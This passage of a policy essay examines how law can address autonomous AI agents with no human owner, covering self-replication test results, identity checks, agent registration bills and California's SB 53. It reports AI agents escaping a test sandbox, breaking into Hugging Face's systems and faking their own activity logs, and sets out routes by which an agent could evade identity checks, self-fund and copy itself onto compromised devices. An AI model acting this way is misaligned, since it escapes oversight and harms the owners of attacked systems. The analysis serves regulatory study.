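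Switching off a dangerous system is still worthwhile, but it doesn't require a conviction. OpenAI began shutting down the models involved within days of linking them to the incident at Hugging Face, sooner than any court could have held a trial. If an agent had no owner, the authorities might only be able to disable it, and they would first have to find the computers running it.

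## Whether identity checks can stop an AI agent that has no owner

California could sue over the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI owned the agents. Lopez imagines an agent called Lucy that has its own crypto wallet and rented server but no owner to sue. Somebody must have started Lucy, perhaps in a research lab or on a teenager's laptop, but investigators might never find out who.

Lucy would still depend on other people's businesses. A hosting company owns the server and could switch it off, and a bank could refuse to open an account. An agent with no owner also has no passport, so a company that required one might turn Lucy away without knowing that Lucy was software. Identity checks can stop agents this way only if they are required for the things an agent needs and agents can't pass them.

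### No confirmed case so far

Nobody appears to have documented an ownerless agent before Lopez's article or in the days since. In October, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI systems had already hacked other people's computers and broken out of their own test environments, but that full escape was still hypothetical, though perhaps near. In June, Bollinger and colleagues proposed ways to detect AI systems operating outside human control, but they could not check their methods against real incidents because nobody had confirmed one.

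Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, described an October case in which a malicious agent looks for exposed AI models, hijacks them and recruits other agents to mine cryptocurrency. The case looks a little like Lucy, but this agent probably has an owner, because normally a person collects the mined coins.

The case does show how hard it would be to confirm that an agent had no owner. Payments in most cryptocurrencies appear on a public ledger, so investigators can often see which wallet received the coins, but not whether a person or a program holds its key. Failing to find an owner therefore does little to prove that there isn't one. Investigators will probably mistake the first ownerless agent for the work of an anonymous criminal for some time, so the lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence than it seems that no such agents exist.

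### Money, accounts, servers and a copy of the model

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines this kind of agent by four properties. It works without real-time human oversight, obtains and spends its own resources without a fixed human sponsor, persists, and adapts. It can fund itself once its expected income covers its running costs. If a suitable server costs $2 an hour, the agent needs about $1,440 a month. An agent that begged for $20 at a time, like the ones iLands created, would need 72 donations a month.

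The most detailed public test of these abilities, the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, dates from 2025 and is now old. It tested seven leading models on the separate tasks an agent would have to perform to copy itself across the internet and stay there. The tests ran in a sealed environment, mostly with simulated banks and cloud companies.

| What the agent needs | Who could refuse it | What the 2025 tests found |
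|---|---|---|
| Money | Banks and payment companies | Models handled cryptocurrency well and persuaded some simulated people to pay them |
| An account that requires identity documents | The company checking the documents | Every model failed |
| Servers | Cloud companies | Models were good at renting servers but poor at building a setup that would last |
| A copy of the model | The developer, unless anyone can download the model | Models struggled against realistic security |

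The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in nine of them at the hardest settings. The institute said that a model which failed some of the tasks probably couldn't replicate in the real world, but it did not claim that passing them all meant a model could.

METR's earlier report, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), was less reassuring. It considered future agents that could do most of this work competently, and found no decisive barrier to their spreading on a large scale. METR estimated that agents that captured 5% of the market in one kind of email fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and thought that basic customer checks would probably not stop them from getting computing power. This doesn't contradict the British results, because METR was considering agents more capable than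 any that existed then.

### Results from 2026

AI models have quickly improved at self-replication tasks. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the average success rate on simplified self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. In May 2026 Palisade Research, a security lab, reported a harder test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to break into a remote computer, set up a working AI model there and hand the task on to the new copy. According to Live in the Future, it succeeded in 81% of attempts, compared with roughly 6% for Anthropic's leading model a year earlier. Claude was presumably copying a different model, because its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are not public.

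Another 2026 study, described in the AI research newsletter Import AI (2026), measured the stages separately. The agent found a weakness about 80% of the time, exploited it in about 53% of those cases and then, with the help of ready-made tools, copied itself in 88% of the cases where the exploit worked, for an overall rate of about 37%. At that rate, an agent that tried three computers would make 1.1 copies on average. A population of agents grows only if each agent makes more than one copy on average before somebody removes it, so even modest defences might make this population shrink.

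*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reported experiments at Anthropic with cheap internet-connected devices such as TV boxes. One small model got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Small models could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. The larger model GLM-5.2 and models stronger than it completed the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match this by the end of 2026 if those models kept improving at their past rate.

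Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. Critics objected that the controlling model ran elsewhere and that the experiments did not show self-replication, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). If a model on an ordinary server controls a network of TV boxes, someone can stop the network by shutting down that server.

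Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) are more cautious still in a review published the same month, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they assessed pointed in opposite directions. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely replication is, and the review covered only models available up to mid-2025. They also point out that the most realistic tests may be impossible to run responsibly. One such test would be to release a self-copying agent on the open internet.

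### Whether the identity check is still the hard step

In 2025 the identity check was one of the hardest steps, since every model failed it. The institute thought this would not last. Image generators had improved since its tests, and it expected later models to produce substantially more convincing documents.

No published test seems to show whether today's models can pass the identity check. By spring 2026, TakeOverBench's page of *RepliBench* scores had gone 13 months without an update, and its top score still belonged to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rise from 5% to 60% in the institute's results covers several tasks together, so it doesn't show how models now do on the identity check.

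An agent can also keep trying. Suppose an identity check catches 95% of false applications, and an agent applies to 50 companies. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one company accepts it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. In practice the results may be correlated, because many companies buy their checks from the same suppliers. The same forgery might then fail at every company or succeed at every company.

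The larger weakness is that an agent can get much of what it needs without an identity check. Anyone can create a crypto wallet or download an open-weight model without showing identification. The American proposal to make cloud companies identify foreign customers never took effect, and many cloud companies will rent a small server to anyone with an email address and a means of payment. The newest replication tests involve breaking into machines, which avoids identity checks altogether. An agent that breaks into a computer or a TV box doesn't have to open an account, because the household that owns the box already passed any checks when it signed up for broadband.

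Agents can also get help from people. The institute concluded that models would struggle to use the ordinary financial system "without human enablers", but an agent with money could pay someone to open an account. The records would then show a real name, but it might belong to a student who thought they were doing an odd job for a start-up.

Checks at the companies that run the most capable models look more promising. Bollinger and colleagues call these companies a chokepoint, because an agent that relies on the best models has to send each step of its reasoning through one of a few large cloud providers. Those providers can see the traffic and the bills. An ownerless agent could avoid them by running a small model on its own hardware, but for now that model would be less capable. Zhou and Freeman's forecast suggests that this disadvantage is shrinking.

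### Tying each agent to a person

Several schemes would give each agent its own identity, linked to someone responsible for it. The most developed proposed American law of this kind is the AI AGENT Act. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, introduced it on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill was still with the Senate's commerce committee when the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine analysed it.

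The bill is mainly about shopping assistants and similar products. It would let people appoint an agent to buy things, manage their social media accounts or book travel, and would require large online platforms to give those agents access. In return, the companies that supply the agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and keep real-time records of what the agents do. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reports that the June draft would require suppliers to link each agent to the identity of its human operator.

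Suppose a registered agent misreads an instruction and orders 400 pairs of shoes. The shop can look up the agent's registration, contact the supplier and find out which customer it was acting for. But the customer never wanted the shoes, and the bill doesn't settle who should bear the loss when an identified agent does something nobody authorised.

The Agent Name Service, a technical project with a similar aim, was launched on 10 November by the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Lopez compares it to the Domain Name System, which translates website names into computer addresses and, together with security certificates, helps people verify who is behind a site. The new service is meant to do the same for agents, so that a victim can trace one to the human who launched it.

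The most common kind of website certificate shows that its holder controls the domain name, but not who the holder is, and fraudsters get them for fake banking sites every day. If the Agent Name Service works the same way, Lucy could have a valid name and still have no owner. To prevent this, somebody would have to check the identity of each person registering an agent, and forged documents could again defeat that check.

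In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose identifiers that carry more information. Each would be attached to a running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, rather than to the model as a whole. They compare this to identifying one particular Boeing 747. Someone dealing with the instance could look up its safety certificates or find out whom to contact if it malfunctioned. At Hugging Face, such an identifier might have led the security team to OpenAI on the first day, if the agents had carried one and not removed it.

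All three schemes are designed to restore part of the assumption that there is a human wrongdoer. They tie each agent to an identifiable person or company, so that a court or regulator has someone to deter. But being tied to an agent doesn't mean that person or company intended harm, which most crimes require. For agents that have an owner, the schemes would be a real improvement because they would make it quicker to find who is responsible for the damage.

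### Agents outside the register

None of these schemes alone makes an unregistered agent visible. A car without number plates stands out because nearly all other cars have them and the police stop those that don't. Similarly, a missing registration matters only where a service checks for registration and refuses agents without it.

It isn't clear how often that would happen under Warner's bill. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, from Senator Mark Warner's office, says that only registered agents will be able to use large platforms on a person's behalf. But it also says platforms "may" refuse a supplier that fails to register, which seems to allow refusal rather than require it. CyberScoop reports that the FTC could remove suppliers from its list but couldn't bar platforms from using agents that don't meet its standards. The draft also covered only platforms with more than 50 million customers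 a month. Lucy would probably rent its server from a small hosting company, which would have no reason to ask whether it was registered.

Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill also doesn't deal with an agent that operates a web browser as if it were the human user. The bill is written for agents that enter a platform through a separate entry point built for them. Lucy would have good reason to pose as a human user instead. Constantin (2026) reported in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that one agent in the British test in July had already faked human identities.

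A platform could keep agents from posing as human users by making every visitor prove that they are a person. That would be a serious burden on everyone else, especially people who have no documents or who have good reasons to stay anonymous. It might be justified for a service that rents out thousands of AI chips, but hardly for an online shoe store.

Some writers would instead deny ownerless agents legal standing. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that granting legal personhood to advanced AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous, and they recommend registration and control by natural persons (human beings, not companies). This could stop an agent from hiding behind a company it runs by itself, but it would do less about an agent that never asked for legal standing.

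Others would try to deter the agent itself. Lopez thinks neither destroying ownerless agents nor waiting to learn whether they are sentient will work, and proposes an AI credit system. The law professor Wulf Kaal has a more precise version, which Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026) summarises. Under certain conditions, the risk of losing a good reputation can discourage an agent from misconduct. If the agent can keep its record, accepting a temporary pause may also serve its goals better than resisting. The prospect of an indefinite pause weakens that incentive and can reverse it.

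Unlike the registration schemes, Kaal's argument doesn't need a human wrongdoer, but it does need the agent to take part. If Lucy has never built a record, it has none to lose, and a copy of Lucy could start with a clean one. Reputation would work only if services refused agents with no history, and registration has the same difficulty.

### Sanctions on software that nobody controlled

American courts have dealt with harmful software that had no owner, though it wasn't AI. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that pools many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't easily tell who paid whom. In 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions that made it illegal for Americans to use Tornado Cash, saying that North Korean hackers had laundered more than $455 million through it.

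At the centre of Tornado Cash were smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain without anyone operating them. In 2020 its developers had permanently given up the power to change or delete most of these programs. Six users sued, and in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) a federal appeals court ruled in their favour. The reasoning was roughly as follows:

1. The sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.
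2. Property is something that a person can own, and an owner can keep other people from using it.
3. Nobody, including the developers, can keep anyone from using these smart contracts.
4. They are therefore not property, and the Treasury can't block them under this law.

The court accepted that criminals were using the software, but said that updating a 1977 law was Congress's job. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

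A legal power can fail for lack of an owner even when officials know exactly which software is causing the trouble. The Treasury found Tornado Cash easily, but Congress had written the law around people and what they own. Judges may be just as reluctant to stretch other laws to cover an ownerless AI agent. Sanctions would be a particularly poor fit, because Lucy has no nationality and might have no connection to a foreign country.

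The case also suggests that refusals by other businesses can help. While the sanctions were in force, many companies stopped dealing with Tornado Cash and its use fell sharply, although anyone with an internet connection could still reach the smart contracts. Prosecutors could still pursue the people who built it. In August 2025 a jury convicted one of the developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges.

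Most AI agents would be easier to stop than Tornado Cash. Its smart contracts run on thousands of computers at once, and users pay for each transaction, so neither an unpaid hosting bill nor the loss of one machine would stop them. Lucy runs on a server that belongs to a hosting company. The company can switch the server off without proving who owns the agent, and will do so if the rent isn't paid. However, Lucy might copy itself to another server before the first one is shut down, whereas the smart contracts can never change or move.

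An agent spread across thousands of household devices would be closer to Tornado Cash because, as Zhou and Freeman note, it would have no central point to shut off. But each device would still have an owner, and the authorities have cleaned up similar networks before. In an operation the US Justice Department announced in January 2024, the FBI used court orders to delete malware from hundreds of American routers that Chinese state hackers had taken over, without having to arrest the hackers first.

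But a search warrant of this kind requires probable cause to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime or something used to commit one. If an AI agent has spread without any human intending it, there may have been no crime under the hacking law. A judge would probably still sign the warrant, because the agent would look like the work of a human hacker and nobody could yet show otherwise.

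## Whether safety duties on developers cover what the misuse rules miss

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to plan for crimes that no human commits. The law explicitly covers harm by an AI system itself, so it can apply when there is no customer to refuse service to and no defendant with criminal intent. It was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack.

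### A crime without a criminal

SB 53 is built around the term "catastrophic risk". The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion is lost or damaged. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

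- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Helping to make a weapon is ordinary misuse, since somebody presumably wants the weapon. The other items don't require any human to want harm.

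An AI agent probably can't commit theft, because theft requires a guilty state of mind. The "if" in SB 53 avoids that problem by putting an imaginary human in the agent's place, much as Paul Ohm did when he suggested reading "employee" for "agent". If an agent empties a pension fund's accounts by impersonating the fund's manager, an official can treat this as theft without deciding whether the agent, or anyone at the developer, intended to steal.

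The wording doesn't entirely remove the question of intent. Suppose the agent sends the money to the wrong account because it misreads a spreadsheet. A human who did the same would be a thief only if they did it on purpose, so the official still has to decide what the imaginary human was thinking, judging only from what the agent did and wrote. Cyberattacks are simpler because the "if" test doesn't apply to them, and evading control doesn't have to resemble a crime.

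The minimum size of harm is a bigger limit. A thousand separate break-ins that each cost $2 million would do $2 billion of damage, but none would reach the threshold. Damage to intangible property such as data counts toward it, but a fall in share price does not.

### What the law makes developers do

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and requires those with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must address risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. These larger developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their internal-use assessments, normally every three months. The law therefore covers models that a developer runs in its own data centre, which a KYC rule misses because there is no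 customer to check.

SB 53 leaves the developer to decide how strict its framework will be. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company can identify a substantial catastrophic risk from a system already in use and have no duty to reduce it. This objection is slightly too strong, because a company can be penalised for breaking a promise in its framework to reduce such a risk. However, a cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise less to avoid that penalty.

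The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalty section doesn't mention them. A press release from state Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, confirms that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, so victims have to rely on the older civil claims.

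### Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in

A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. There are four kinds of incident:

| What a developer must report | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury | No known injuries |
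| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | No known damage on that scale |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but there were no known injuries |
| A model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

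The exclusion is narrower than that, because it appears only in the part on deception and covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. According to Mission Local, the agents also faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like an attempt to defeat monitoring. One could therefore reasonably argue that OpenAI had to report the attack, but one would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

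Snow spoke before METR and OpenAI published their detailed reports in late August. The office does not seem to have changed its position since. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make AI companies report every security incident.

Wiener's press release had described a broader duty, listing "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" among the incidents to report. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the tech industry had weakened the bill. The part of SB 53 that protects whistleblowers is still slightly broader than the part on reporting. It counts unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident if the access damages property, whereas the part on reporting counts it only if it kills or injures someone.

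Even a reported incident might not become public, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office or the Attorney General may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and from 2027 the office will give the legislature and governor an anonymised yearly summary. SB 53 has also played little visible part in the state's response to the break-in. The Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI does not list it among the statutes in its caption.

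In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company had previously opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of SB 1047, an earlier bill by Wiener that Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, and Wiener believes it would have covered the break-in.

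### Other laws, bills and promises

Other governments have adopted or proposed similar duties, with very different legal force.

| Measure | Main addition to SB 53 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports within 72 hours | Binding from January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | Binding from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Assessment of loss of control, and reports on cyberattacks within five days | The Act is binding, the code is voluntary |
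| Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill | Government tests of advanced AI | Not yet law |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Security standards for organisations that use agents | Not yet law, and voluntary for most organisations |
| White House accord | Outside auditors and board reviews | None |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the three state laws all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The 72-hour reporting deadline does little if an incident never counts as reportable, so the law's usefulness depends largely on whether New York reads its threshold as narrowly as California does.

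Illinois makes a more important change with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Auditors don't have to wait for an incident, so one who visited OpenAI in spring 2026 might have noticed that the company wasn't running its best monitoring system on its hacking tests. But a yearly visit would not catch an attack that lasts two and a half days.

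The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes the problem most directly. It defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment, deception and self-replication among the possible sources. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise not to proceed with a model whose risks are unacceptable, but each company judges that for itself.

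The code's reporting rule is also much broader than California's. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody died. OpenAI signed the code, and on 20 July it linked its agents to the break-in, so it might have had to report by 25 July. The main doubt is whether the rule covers the research model that did most of the damage, because the AI Act mainly applies to models that companies put on the market. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was on sale. The European Commission could not fine developers under these rules until 2 August.

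In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that the AI Act suits agents. They argue that it rests on the tacit assumptions that an AI system's risks stay fairly stable after release and that responsibility divides clearly among the humans involved. But an agent can take on new risks when an operator connects it to new tools, and the developer may never learn of the connection.

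A federal bill by senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for the risk of "adverse AI incidents". Roll Call reports that these could include loss of control as well as foreign adversaries turning a system into a weapon. As introduced in 2025, the bill would forbid developers to release an advanced system without taking part in the testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day. That penalty is much stronger than SB 53's, but it depends on release, so it wouldn't apply to a developer that is still testing a model on its own computers.

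The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members introduced in September, is aimed mostly at operators. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards for using agents securely, including tamper-proof logs and a continuous inventory of all the agents an organisation runs. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but companies bidding for federal contracts would come under pressure to follow them (Sabin, 2026, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*). One sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, said companies needed to "know exactly who's behind" the agents on their networks. His concern is again with identifying a person, although the logs would be useful even if no one were behind the agents.

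Sabin also mentions a July bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading developers to slow down or shut down dangerous models. Such an order would require a developer to receive it, but not proof that anyone had done wrong.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord, the four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. President Trump called it "morally binding", and CBS News reported in *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) that the standards are voluntary.

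The accord had no deadlines until December. The companies have now agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company that broke its promise would face no penalty under the accord, but it might face a claim for misleading the public. California makes such a claim as part of its case against OpenAI.

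### Misalignment in developers' own frameworks

Since SB 53 and the accord leave so much to developers, the content of their safety frameworks matters. The leading frameworks set thresholds for misuse in biology, chemistry and hacking, and also address misalignment, though often less firmly. For example, OpenAI's framework lists a model's "ability and propensity" to undermine its safeguards as a research category, meaning a subject for further study. In the 2025 version, only "tracked" categories, such as biological and hacking capabilities, have thresholds that trigger safeguards.

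Google DeepMind's framework covers misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Anthropic's framework recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that models with a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge won't carry out catastrophic sabotage. Meta's framework commits the company to proceed only if it judges that catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels.

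Developers can also change these documents. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days but doesn't need anyone's approval. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if they approached certain danger levels.

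Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, objects to the whole approach. In these frameworks and the laws based on them, it is the model that deceives, escapes or pursues its own goals, so the model is on trial and the people who built it are not. Singhal's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model's judgement comes from people. They produced its training data, ranked its answers and wrote the principles it is supposed to follow. They also set the thresholds that decide which safeguards surround it.
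2. When a model "goes rogue", it crosses a line that people drew, in a situation they did not foresee.
3. If investigators blame the model, the company responds by fixing the model, and the human decisions stay out of the record.
4. The frameworks show at most that a model stays within limits its developer chose. They don't show that the risk is one society would accept.

Singhal compares a trained model to a speed bump, which slows drivers down as its engineer intended even when the engineer is absent. The comparison is limited because a speed bump never surprises its engineer. Singhal accepts that training can produce behaviour nobody anticipated, but holds that only people and institutions can be responsible for it.

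SB 53's reporting rules partly support this criticism. The state's reporting form must cover the date of an incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. It doesn't have to cover who approved the test, who switched off the safeguards or who saw the warnings. Singhal wants incident reports to include who decided. That would be an easy and useful change, and it would also help a court judge whether the company had been careless.

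The criticism is weaker on who bears the duties. SB 53 describes misconduct by a model, but the developer has to write the framework, report the incident and pay the penalty. Singhal acknowledges that these documents place duties on developers, and leaves open how well the safeguards work. Singhal also objects that SB 53 leaves out the intentions of the people around the model. That omission is useful when no human directed the harm, because a rule that depended on those intentions would fail in the same cases as criminal law.

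### When developers' duties fail too

Safety duties on developers can apply without a human wrongdoer, but only if investigators can identify the developer, the law covers it, and it notices the problem. Suppose there are 100 harmful incidents that no human directed. If investigators can identify the developer in 90, the law covers the developer in 60 of those, and the developer notices the problem in 30 of those, the duty to report can apply to at most 30 incidents. That could still be a large improvement on the misuse rules, which might catch hardly any of the 100.

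In the Hugging Face incident, the misuse rules and SB 53 failed for different reasons. The misuse rules did not apply because there was no outside customer or guilty mind. SB 53 covered OpenAI, but its definition of a reportable incident was too narrow, at least as officials read it. Legislators can fix that definition by lowering the reporting threshold, but they cannot supply a guilty mind by amending the misuse rules.

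Detection is harder to fix. California alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's account differs. Either way, the company made the connection about a week after the attack had ended. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for monitoring, and its 15-day reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its agents badly will have less to report.

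Better models may make this worse. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told senators in September that capable but misaligned agents could hide their goals and actions to avoid being caught, as LaCasse reports. Developers would then fail to report the most dangerous cases because they wouldn't know about them. Limits on what a model may do could fail at the same time, because developers also rely on monitoring to enforce them.

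Outsiders could reduce this dependence on the developer. Hobbhahn wants independent researchers to have the same access as employees throughout development, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants developers to disclose their incident logs to third parties. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, concludes that California needs stronger independent assessment and fuller incident reports (Ziosi 2026). OpenAI's limits on METR's review of the break-in show that the terms of access would matter.

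The three state laws are also vulnerable to federal preemption. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and Congress could preempt the New York and Illinois laws in the same act.

Most of these duties, like the misuse rules, would not cover an agent with no owner, though some might. If the agent ran on a stolen copy of a large developer's model and killed someone, the developer would still have to report the incident under SB 53 after learning of it. Nobody would have to report the same incident if the agent ran on a small open-weight model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations.
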